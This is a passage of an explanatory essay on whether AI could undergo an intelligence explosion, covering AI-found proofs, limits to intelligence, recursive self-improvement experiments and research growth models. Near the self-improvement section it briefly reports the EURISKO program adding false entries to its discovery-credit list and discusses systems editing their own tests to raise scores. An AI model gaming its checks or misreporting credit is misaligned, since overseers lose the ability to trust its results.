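The most striking case of many agents at work is a proof that OpenAI published on September 8, 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether they allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The proof shows that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem statement allows.

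OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model needed 17 more hours to put the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The agents sent one another 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Someone reading eight hours a day would need over 2,000 years to read it all. An OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

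If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, that would equal a century of continuous work by one agent. But the agents also used a new model that OpenAI calls "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, and they switched to an improved version of it partway through. OpenAI's account includes no trial with a single agent or an older model, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from the number of agents.

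People also steered the search. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it doesn't. After about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the researchers moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

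The agents also had a good starting point. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows to make a fluid blow up, but their method required an outside force that was not smooth. Quanta Magazine reports that the AI-assisted work relied heavily on this method.

The credit is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used AI to solve a related problem with an outside force. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI began working on such forces after hearing about their work. He has also suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from work the pair did with its products. OpenAI says that rumours prompted its effort, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use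 of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It acknowledges that the pair solved the related problem first.

The dispute also affects what we can learn from the case about large numbers of agents. A rumour that a problem has been solved makes it more attractive to work on, and a hint about the method can remove most of the search. If the agents had such help, their numbers contributed less to the result.

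### Where quantity can replace quality

Many attempts can replace insight when each one has some chance of success. If that chance is one in 10,000, then 10,000 independent attempts have about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success, and 50,000 have more than a 99 percent chance. But if each attempt has no chance of success, making more of them doesn't help. *Danus* (2026), which describes a system of many agents for mathematical research, reports a limit of this kind. Extra agents helped when a path to the solution existed and they only had to find it, but when they reached an impasse, a person had to supply the missing idea.

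Success also has to be easy to recognise. Making many attempts is therefore most useful for finding proofs, speeding up programs and breaking into computer systems, where a machine can test the result. It is less useful for medical advice or for choosing a research question, where it may take years to tell a good answer from a bad one. Dividing the work among many agents helps only if they can also make progress on separate parts or try different approaches.

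Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would make current AI systems good at everything. Much of their recent progress came from training on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and performance may level off on tasks without such a check. AI research includes both kinds of task. Researchers can easily measure whether a new program runs faster on the same chip, but they have no simple test for which untried idea will matter most in the next generation of models. A labour explosion would therefore speed up work on faster programs more reliably than the search for important new ideas.

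## Is there an upper limit to intelligence?

A company cannot exceed the best possible performance by running more AI researchers or making them think faster. If that limit is only slightly above what people can do, machines will soon reach it and stop improving, but if it is far above, it may not matter for a long time.

### Games with a best strategy

Hutter starts with a world that consists only of noughts and crosses, where the aim is to win or at least draw. There are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares, so a computer can quickly check every possible game and find a strategy that never loses. Nobody can play more intelligently than that. A computer a billion times as fast would find equally good moves sooner, so a speed explosion in this world would not cause an intelligence explosion.

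Chess has a best strategy too, which is to follow every line of play to its end and work backwards. But chess has more than 10<sup>44</sup> legal positions, and a computer that examined a trillion a second would need over 10<sup>24</sup> years to get through them all. Programs can therefore keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. Hutter thinks the universe may hold enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

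The universal intelligence formula has a ceiling of this kind, because its scores lie between 0 and 1 and no computer can run AIXI, the highest-scoring agent. Scores therefore cannot grow without end, which at first seems to rule out an intelligence explosion.

Hutter argues that whether intelligence has an upper limit can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose perfect chess scores 1, and the best program scores 0.5 after half a year, 0.9 after nine-tenths of a year, and so on up to 1 at the end of the year. If each score is converted to 1/(1 − score), 0.5 becomes 2, 0.9 becomes 10, and 0.99 becomes 100. The new score becomes infinite at the end of the year, even though the programs play exactly the same moves. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program that scores 0.991 is only a tiny bit better than one that scores 0.990.

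Even among machines close to the upper limit of intelligence, a slight lead could decide which survived or held power, much as a fraction of a second can decide a race. Hutter admits that this analogy is weak.

### Infinities that belong to the scale

The choice of scale also affects ordinary measurements of AI. Ord points out that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, they would still have to decide what numbers to give them. The table shows how much this matters in chess, using an imaginary program that gains 100 Elo rating points a year on an opponent who never improves.

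| Year | Rating lead | Odds of beating the opponent | Expected share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially, and the share of points levels off. Ord therefore objects when papers contrast the "linear" progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere.

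Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does. Ratings and odds are similar because a rating is a logarithm of the odds, and the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit, only more slowly. If one became infinite on a certain date, so would the other. The choice between them therefore doesn't affect whether growth is singular, but it does affect whether growth is exponential or super-exponential. The share of points is not similar to either, since it can never exceed 100 percent.

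Some infinities in physics result from the choice of coordinates. Karl Schwarzschild's description of a black hole, published in 1916, contained an infinity at the hole's outer boundary and another at its centre. Physicists took decades to establish that changing coordinates removes the infinity at the boundary but not the one at the centre. Ord borrows their terms, "coordinate singularity" for the removable kind and "essential singularity" for the other.

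A coordinate singularity could really happen in measures of reliability. If an AI gets a share p of its tasks right, it completes an average of 1/(1 − p) tasks per mistake, which is Hutter's formula again. Suppose p rises from 95 percent by one percentage point a month. The number of tasks per mistake goes from 20 to 25, 33, 50 and 100, and then becomes infinite. A plot of this number alone would show singular growth, even though p rose by only one point each month.

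Time horizons behave in much the same way. An AI with a 1 percent chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work has a time horizon of about 69 hours. If the chance falls to 0.1 percent, the horizon is about 693 hours, and if it falls to zero, the horizon is infinite. METR could not have observed an infinite horizon when Ord wrote, because its longest tasks took people 16 hours. Even if a system's horizon were infinite, Ord adds, another system might solve much harder problems with much less compute. Conversely, a test score that flattens out near 100 percent shows that the test has too few hard questions, and is little evidence of a ceiling on the system's ability.

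### Limits on every reasoner

Some limits remain even if the scale changes. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted, which would make the prediction wrong.

Turing showed that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but better reasoning can still settle particular cases. For example, a program can search for an exception to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, and stop if it finds one. Nobody knew whether this program would ever stop until November 2026, when a proof of the hypothesis showed that it would not. Turing's limit applies to people and computers alike, so it does not place a ceiling on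 intelligence near the human level.

Other problems are solvable but take too long. In *Efficiency Theory*, Yampolskiy (2011) defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms more efficient than trying every possibility. He connects its upper limit to the open question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe the two differ. If they do, there is no efficient general method for the hardest problems in NP, such as many kinds of timetabling, and Yampolskiy concludes that intelligence would have an upper limit.

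The proof would limit what extra intelligence can achieve on those problems. If the work doubles with each additional class in a timetable, a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more classes in the same time. But the limit applies to exact methods that work for every case. A school needs a good timetable for its own classes, and a cleverer program might find one quickly. Nothing about P and NP suggests that people are already close to the best possible at finding such timetables.

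Chaotic systems sometimes set a much closer limit. Small errors in today's weather measurements grow until they spoil the forecast. If the error doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks, not far beyond what today's computer forecasts achieve. Ord mentions unbalanced games as another case. A perfect chess player who starts without a queen can still lose to a much less intelligent opponent.

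A reasoner is also limited by its data. After 100 tosses of a roughly fair coin, the best possible estimate of its bias is still uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and it takes 10,000 tosses to reduce that to one point. Anyone who can do simple statistics can already make this estimate, and a superhuman mind could do better only by choosing better experiments. Lack of data may even keep AI systems below the human level, since their training data contain little of what people can't put into words, which may include how a nurse notices that a patient is getting worse.

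### Physics and today's methods

The physical limits on computing are much further away. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second. Hutter cites estimates that the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. Even at the higher figure, an ideal computer using the same power could perform about 700,000 erasures for each operation. A machine can also use more than 20 watts, and a 100-megawatt data centre uses five million times as much.

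Hutter thinks today's computers are so far from these limits that turning the whole Earth into ideal computers would transform the world beyond recognition. Beyond the solar system, the percentage growth rate would have to keep falling, because a civilisation that spreads at a constant speed reaches only eight times the volume in twice the time. Ord concludes that an intelligence that needed the resources of a galaxy would take a very long time to appear.

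Machines might stop improving well before they reach any physical limit. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other program that uses the same compute. Nobody knows where these two limits are. Ord also allows that an intelligence explosion could stall because the AI that started it has some weakness, or because the systems become too large and complicated to improve. Different explosions could then end at different levels of intelligence, and none would have to produce the perfectly rational or all-knowing machine that some discussions assume.

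A ceiling is also hard to detect from below. Ord uses a standard equation for growth that levels off:

dA/dt = kA − kA<sup>2</sup>/K

Here A is the AI's ability, K is the ceiling and k sets the speed of growth. Suppose ability starts at 1, has a ceiling of 1,000, and would double every year without it. After five years ability is 31, compared with 32 without the ceiling. After ten years it is about 506 instead of 1,024, and after fifteen it is 970 and has almost stopped growing. No realistic measurement would distinguish the two curves during the first five years.

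### A ceiling just above the human level

Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018), in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, propose that the upper limit of intelligence is "not much higher than the human-level". Their proposal depends on distinguishing how many problems a system can solve from how fast that number grows as it learns. Pei Wang bases his definition of intelligence on adaptation, and the three count only the rate of growth as intelligence.

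They describe four kinds of system. An ordinary program's ability is constant, so its intelligence is zero. Most machine-learning programs improve until they approach a limit, so their learning rate falls towards zero. A truly general AI would keep learning at a steady rate, with no upper limit on the problems it could eventually solve. A singularity would need the fourth kind, in which ability and learning rate both grow exponentially, and they doubt that anyone can build it. They observe that the exponential growth people cite as evidence has never come from a single system improving itself.

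On this view, a machine could far outperform people on most problems without being more intelligent. To be more intelligent, it would need a completely different way of thinking that was better at adapting. Wang, Liu and Dougherty do not rule this out but see no solid evidence for it. They distrust the usual argument that, because people are more intelligent than dogs and dogs more than worms, there are also levels of intelligence above ours.

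Hutter uses the ladder argument and finds it plausible. He sees no good reason why humans should be near the top of even the biological scale, though he can't rule out that people are already almost as good as possible at achieving their goals. In that case, people could record a society of superhuman machines, play it back in slow motion and understand what was happening. Neither side has much evidence. Wang, Liu and Dougherty are right that a ladder with three known rungs need not have a fourth, but they don't explain why evolution should have stopped so close to the top.

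An explosion could still happen under their hypothesis, because a ceiling on how much a mind learns from each hour of its own experience does not limit how fast it goes through those hours. If a person and a machine both gain 10 points of ability per thousand hours of their own experience, but the machine runs and gets its experience a hundred times as fast, it gains 1,000 points while the person gains 10. Measured in its own time, the machine is only as intelligent as the person, but it learns a hundred times as fast in real time, and that figure would rise if it used its skill to design faster chips.

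### Whether minds fit on one line

All these arguments about a ceiling assume that minds can be ranked from bottom to top on a single line. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the use of information to achieve goals in environments, and point out that there are vast numbers of possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them. People cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, but it would be arbitrary to exclude such tasks for that reason.

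If minds can't be ranked in a single order, intelligence can't be the quantity that grows exponentially in an intelligence explosion. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, sometimes within the same field. They think this is more likely than a machine that outperforms people at virtually everything.

The objection applies only to some comparisons. Suppose system A scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in planning events, while system B scores 60 and 80. With equal weights, B leads 70 to 67.5, but if mathematics counts for 60 percent, A leads 73 to 68. A system C that scored 97 and 85 would beat both whatever the weights. This gives a partial ordering like Yudkowsky's, which ranks some pairs of systems without a single scale.

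The argument for an explosion may not need that much, since Chalmers's version without the word "intelligence" relies only on particular abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case therefore weakens the claim that a single measure of intelligence will rise sharply, but not the claim that one important ability will. It also suggests that there is no single ceiling. A child can reach the ceiling in noughts and crosses, short-range weather forecasting seems to have one not far above today's best programs, and nobody has found one for mathematics.

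### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest challenge to the idea of a ceiling near the human level also comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. People had tried to prove it for 167 years.

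The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof-checking language. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

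Few people had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A panel of people with strong forecasting records gave only a 10 percent chance that any further Millennium Prize Problem would be solved before the end of the year. The mathematician Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that AI has now overtaken people in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours".

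The result is strong evidence against a ceiling at the human level for solving mathematical problems. It also shows that the limits of silicon chips and neural networks in mathematics lie above anything people had managed without them. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do alone. In Anthropic's account of an attempt published in August, Claude could not resolve the hypothesis but produced a lesser result along the way. The successful attempt took months of expert guidance (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. By Alpöge's account, Claude was far ahead near the end, but Alpöge had chosen the direction.

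Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a rival 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil reported that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

Wang, Liu and Dougherty could accept all this without giving up their hypothesis, because they always expected computers to beat people at solving problems. They would ask how quickly Claude learns compared with people, which the proof of one theorem doesn't show. A fair test would give Claude and a graduate student the same few worked examples in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics and compare their progress.

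The proof also doesn't show that Claude thinks in a way people could never follow. Alpöge withheld the written versions, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Torres stresses that the Lean checks confirm the result without explaining it. But mathematicians have only begun to extract the ideas, and Alpöge expects the argument to become far simpler and short versions to follow fairly quickly.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning against inferring broad ability from excellent performance on one type of task applies well here. Williams similarly suggests that the skill may not transfer far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. But Williams also thinks that proving the hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimisation that improves AI models. If so, it could foreshadow faster progress in AI. The resemblance is incomplete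 because volunteers could check 17 million lines of proof in a day, while testing a new training method can take months.

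## Does the power to improve itself give a system open-ended growth?

Even if the limits on intelligence are far above the human level, a system needs some way to keep improving until it reaches them. Whether self-improvement levels off depends largely on what the system improves and whether this makes the next improvement easier.

### Three things called self-improvement

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in that phrase is. People use "self-improvement" for at least three things:

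- A system can learn within a fixed design. AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017, taught itself to play Go far better than any person, but its learning method was the work of people and never changed.
- A system can edit its own code. An AI agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. The agent can rewrite the scaffold while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same.
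- A system can build a successor, for instance by training a new model.

Good's argument is about building successors. A system that edits its own code can also start an intelligence explosion if each version is better than the last at making the next edit. Learning within a fixed design is not enough by itself. AlphaGo Zero, for example, got better at Go without getting better at designing Go programs. But a system that learned to design AI could then build a successor.

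The "self" in self-improvement can be larger than a single program. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole system of AI research and development, in which better AI makes later research more productive. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that people who build software agents now use the term more narrowly, for loops that improve the software around an unchanging model.

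### Ability and the rate of learning

Wang, Liu and Dougherty find three presumptions in the claim that AI will lead to a singularity:

1. A real number can measure a system's intelligence.
2. AI should be able to raise its intelligence through learning or recursive self-improvement.
3. Once AI passes the human level, people will see its whole future as a single point, because they will not be able to comprehend it.

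*Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* accepts for the sake of argument that a number S(t) could measure how well a system solves problems at time t. But it reserves the word "intelligence" for S′(t), the rate at which S is rising, because it associates the word more with abilities a system has learned than with those it started with.

Intelligence tests seem to measure S, but the original intelligence quotient divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age, so a ten-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. If people start life with similar abilities, a higher score for one's age means faster learning. Machines can start with very different abilities, so their scores are weak evidence of how fast they learn.

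Wang, Liu and Dougherty call their four types of system blue, pink, green and red, after the colours of the curves in their graph. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Type | S(t), with t in years | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: constant | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| P: levelling off | 100 × (1 − 0.5<sup>t</sup>) | 50 | 88 | 97 | 99.9 |
| G: steadily rising | 20t | 20 | 60 | 100 | 200 |
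| R: exponential | 2<sup>t</sup> | 2 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 |

Each type has the highest score in one of the four years, so a single test can't show which type a system is. Wang, Liu and Dougherty rank R first by rate of learning, then G, P and B, but this order holds only in the long run. At the end of year 1, P is gaining about 35 points a year, G 20 and R 1.4. If intelligence were S′(t), a routine machine-learning program early in its training could be more intelligent than a general AI.

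They see no convincing evidence that anyone could build an R-type system. Such a system would have to keep improving its own way of learning. Trying many designs to find a better one takes a lot of time and memory, and a bad change can cripple the system. People can adjust their own way of thinking only slowly and slightly. Evolution has changed it more, but over many generations, and its failures were usually fatal.

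Letting a program edit its source code does not remove these difficulties. Languages such as Lisp have long allowed this, and a program can get the same effects by changing its data.

They also reject the third presumption. The designer of a G-type system specifies how it learns, so people would still understand in principle how it works, even if it solved far more problems than they could.

Defining intelligence as the rate of learning mostly fails to address Good's argument, which requires machines that are better than people at designing machines. Designing machines is a problem to solve, so skill at it counts towards S. Since S has no upper limit in a G-type system, such a system might eventually design AI better than anyone. It could then build a successor with a better way of learning, without changing its own. Wang's team, whose members have a mostly innate way of thinking, is attempting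 something similar by designing a machine that learns.

If no mind could learn much faster than a human, as one hypothesis holds, that limit would still prevent open-ended growth. Wang, Liu and Dougherty were also right in 2018 that nobody had demonstrated a system that improved faster as a result of improving itself. Researchers have since run experiments to try to build one.

### Chollet's case against an explosion

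Two years before he published his definition of intelligence, Chollet wrote the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). Yudkowsky quotes and answers it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone cannot raise it without limit. He doubts that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would probably have known fewer than 5,000 words.

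Chollet argues that most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and science. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly separates an individual's intelligence from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with technology. Chollet concludes that it takes a civilisation to create a superhuman AI, and that such an AI could not build something superior to itself, just as a single person could not.

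Chollet adds that self-improving processes are common and do not explode. Better manufacturing robots help make better manufacturing robots, and investors who make money have more to invest. Sooner or later, another part of the process becomes a bottleneck. He considers science the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI and thinks its progress is roughly linear. He argues that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields.

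Chollet also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. The computer scientist Aaronson considers the theorem trivial and no guide to the limits of AI, though he finds some valuable criticisms elsewhere in the essay. Yudkowsky explains the mistake with a coin. Among all possible sequences of tosses, a run of a thousand heads is followed by tails as often as by heads, but a real coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row is almost certainly biased. So a method that learns from patterns can do much better than chance on real-world problems.

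Yudkowsky answers the argument from culture with the example of AlphaGo Zero. People built up their knowledge of Go over generations, and even the most talented person could not rediscover it alone and then beat the masters. The program did so in three days. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so this is weak evidence about AI research. A better reply today is that language models learn from much of what civilisation has written down, and can do a lot of AI research on computers without a human body or childhood.

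He has a stronger objection to the claim that such processes cannot grow exponentially, because the world economy does, as people have found ways around one bottleneck after another. But at recent growth rates, the economy takes more than twenty years to double. Bottlenecks can slow growth while leaving it exponential, so this example doesn't support an explosion.

Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blames human institutions, and points out that every new person has to learn everything again, while a machine could copy what another has learned. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) accepts parts of Chollet's essay but thinks science has been accelerating, because scientists use its results to build better tools. Neither offers a measure of scientific progress that would settle the question. Chollet's claim that mathematics was advancing little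 faster than in 1920 no longer holds after the AI proofs of 2026.

In a later interview, published by AI Podcast Clips as *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet restated his doubts, objecting that the idea of an explosion relies on an unstated definition of intelligence. His 2019 paper supplied a definition. The Decoder reports that he has since compared skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. By March 2026 he was trying to build such an intelligence from first principles, according to Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026).

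### From proof to trial and error

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. The program has a measure of success and a description of its own code, and it searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would bring a higher expected score than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, it makes the change, which can affect any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

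The proof means every change is an improvement in expectation. But it doesn't mean there will be many improvements or large ones, so even a perfect Gödel machine might make a few small changes and then find no more.

The greater obstacle is that such proofs are rarely possible for real AI systems. For example, a new testing tool might help an agent when it runs on one model but hinder it when it runs on another. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody had a feasible way to build a self-rewriting system of this kind until capable language-model agents appeared.

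Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with tests. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks an agent, usually one that scores well and has few descendants. That agent analyzes its own test records, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive. Agents with poor scores stay too, because their descendants sometimes do better. Scores fell twice in the line that led to the best agent.

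After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full test. The agents had modified themselves to use more precise editing tools and to make several attempts and choose the best, which uses more compute.

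The improvements also helped other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original code solved 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the rewritten code 59.5 percent.

In a comparison run, only the original agent made changes. Gains tapered off quickly, so the improved agents seem to have been better at making improvements. But the model and the rules for choosing agents stayed fixed throughout. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains.

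Later scaffolds have reached much higher scores. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview on a Chinese technology site, a system called ELITE went from 60.0 to 85.6 percent on the harder SWE-bench Pro without any change to its model. A system can therefore improve substantially while its model stays fixed, but it will probably reach a ceiling eventually, as *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues. On that view, unbounded improvement would require changing the model's weights or architecture and using tests that change as the system improves.

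### Do improved systems improve faster?

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving itself. This is plausible because self-improvement is a coding task. But an agent that learned to write better poems would not become better at editing its own code.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore put the part that does a task and the part that makes improvements into one program that can edit both. They first ran it for 100 rounds on two tasks, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. The improving part added to itself a memory of earlier attempts and a way to track which changes had helped.

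Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether this skill carried over to grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They gave different versions of the improving part 50 rounds to produce a better grader, without letting these versions change themselves further. The original version usually made no progress, with a median score of 0. The version with experience from the other tasks reached 0.63 out of 1. When they transferred only the improving part, the score was almost the same, at 0.62.

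This is good evidence that a system can learn to improve things and use that skill in a new field. But the starting point was very low, since the initial graders scored zero only because they did not answer in the required format.

A longer run also suggests that the gains levelled off. Given 200 rounds and allowed to keep rewriting the part that makes improvements, the experienced system reached 0.64, only 0.01 more than in the shorter test. A system that started from scratch reached 0.61, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The experienced system started ahead, but most of its lead had disappeared by the end. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that progress gets harder near the top of such a scale, and they do not claim to have shown accelerating or unbounded improvement.

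Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, started with a stronger improver. Their system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that does AI research tasks such as training models. Each version gets the same budget in dollars, so a higher score has to come from a better method rather than more compute. AIDE² selects versions by their scores on data the agent never sees.

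In eight days AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Its score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that people had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the human-designed one on four outside tests, including one on weather forecasting. The accepted changes came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so they did not become more frequent over time. Two more runs accepted only two and four changes.

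However, the human-designed agent had done all the rewriting, so this run did not show that the improved agents were better at it. Srikanth and colleagues tested this in what they call an "ignition test". They let the version from step 47 improve itself for 50 steps, and had the human-designed agent work on the same version for as long. Each did this three times, and their average final scores were almost identical (0.780 and 0.782). The self-improved agent got close to its final score sooner, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to draw a conclusion.

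Together, the two experiments suggest that a crude improver can learn to do its job much better, but they don't yet suggest that a good one can keep improving itself. In a wider survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) similarly concludes that some systems have improved how they produce later updates, but none has shown reliably accelerating self-improvement.

In both experiments, people chose the tests and the rules for selecting agents, although the final agent in AIDE² fixed a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed. Keeping a system from changing its own tests limits what it can improve, but a system that could edit them might raise its score without getting any better. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) reports that EURISKO, a 1981 program that revised its own rules, learned to add false entries to the list of who had made each discovery.

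### Improving how models are trained

Other experiments use AI agents to improve model training, which is closer to building a successor. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent work for two days on the training program of a small language model. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made training faster. Together, these changes also cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11 percent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

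Karpathy called the system "autoresearch". The agent did real research, but it did not improve itself. The model it worked on was far too small to replace the one it ran on, so the next session started with the same agent. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha reports that some gains from one session did not recur in the next.

Similar projects show how such gains can run out. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes a language model that ran its own training experiments in several phases. Progress was measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The best result went from 1.0101 to 0.9907, then to 0.9587 and finally to 0.9578. The second gain was larger than the first, but the third was less than a thirtieth of the second.

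*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) offers a proof that its agent will approach the best score it can reach by editing the training program. The agent was still improving after a week. But the proof also implies that the agent can't do better than the best program within its reach.

A few systems change their own weights. Huxiu describes an experiment called Self-Rewriting, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited its own weights. It improved for eight consecutive rounds and gained 6.6 percentage points on unfamiliar mathematics problems. Smaller models gained nothing or damaged themselves, much as Wang, Liu and Dougherty had warned. Editing weights is closer than rewriting a scaffold to what an intelligence explosion would require, but eight rounds are too few to show whether the gains would continue.

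Testing a change can cost far more than proposing it. Huxiu reports that in the study RSI Tax, testing made up 74.8 to 93.6 percent of the total cost. An AI that could propose the same changes at no cost would reduce the cost of each round by only about 6 to 25 percent. It could save much more by proposing better changes, since AIDE² rejected 92 of its 99 rewrites.

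## Can AI progress accelerate with fixed computing power?

The experiments with self-improving agents are too small to show whether AI research could keep speeding itself up, so several researchers have used growth models and the history of AI research to estimate what would happen if AIs did the work. In the strictest version of the question, the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. If progress still kept accelerating because the AIs kept finding better ways to use the same chips, it would be a software intelligence explosion.

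In 2012 Hutter judged that an intelligence explosion with fixed compute "seems implausible", even with better algorithms. He pictured a society of simulated people on a computer that never grows. They would have inventions, fashions and art, and perhaps sudden upheavals, but they could not build faster computers. Hutter gave little reason for this judgement, though he remarked, about a slightly different case, that a limit on each individual's compute keeps its intelligence bounded. But the bound may be far away, and growth could accelerate for years before nearing it.

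### When AIs do the research

Most of the models start from the Jones equation that Ord uses, with δ (delta) as the constant that sets the overall pace:

dA/dt = δ × L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>

A is again the efficiency of AI and L the amount of research labour. Duplicated work lowers λ, and β is higher the faster ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A takes twice as much work as the one before. When AIs do all the research on a fixed amount of compute, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>, so it keeps rising if λ is greater than β. A single number, the returns ratio, expresses the same condition:

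r = λ ÷ β

Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1, slows down if r is less than 1, and is exponential if r is exactly 1. The ratio is also roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. For example, if doubling that total makes AI four times as efficient, r is 2.

The table shows how small differences in r affect later doublings of efficiency when the first takes 12 months and researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1). Each doubling then takes 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup> times as long as the one before.

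| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 14.3 months | 12 months | 10.7 months |
| Third doubling | 17.0 months | 12 months | 9.5 months |
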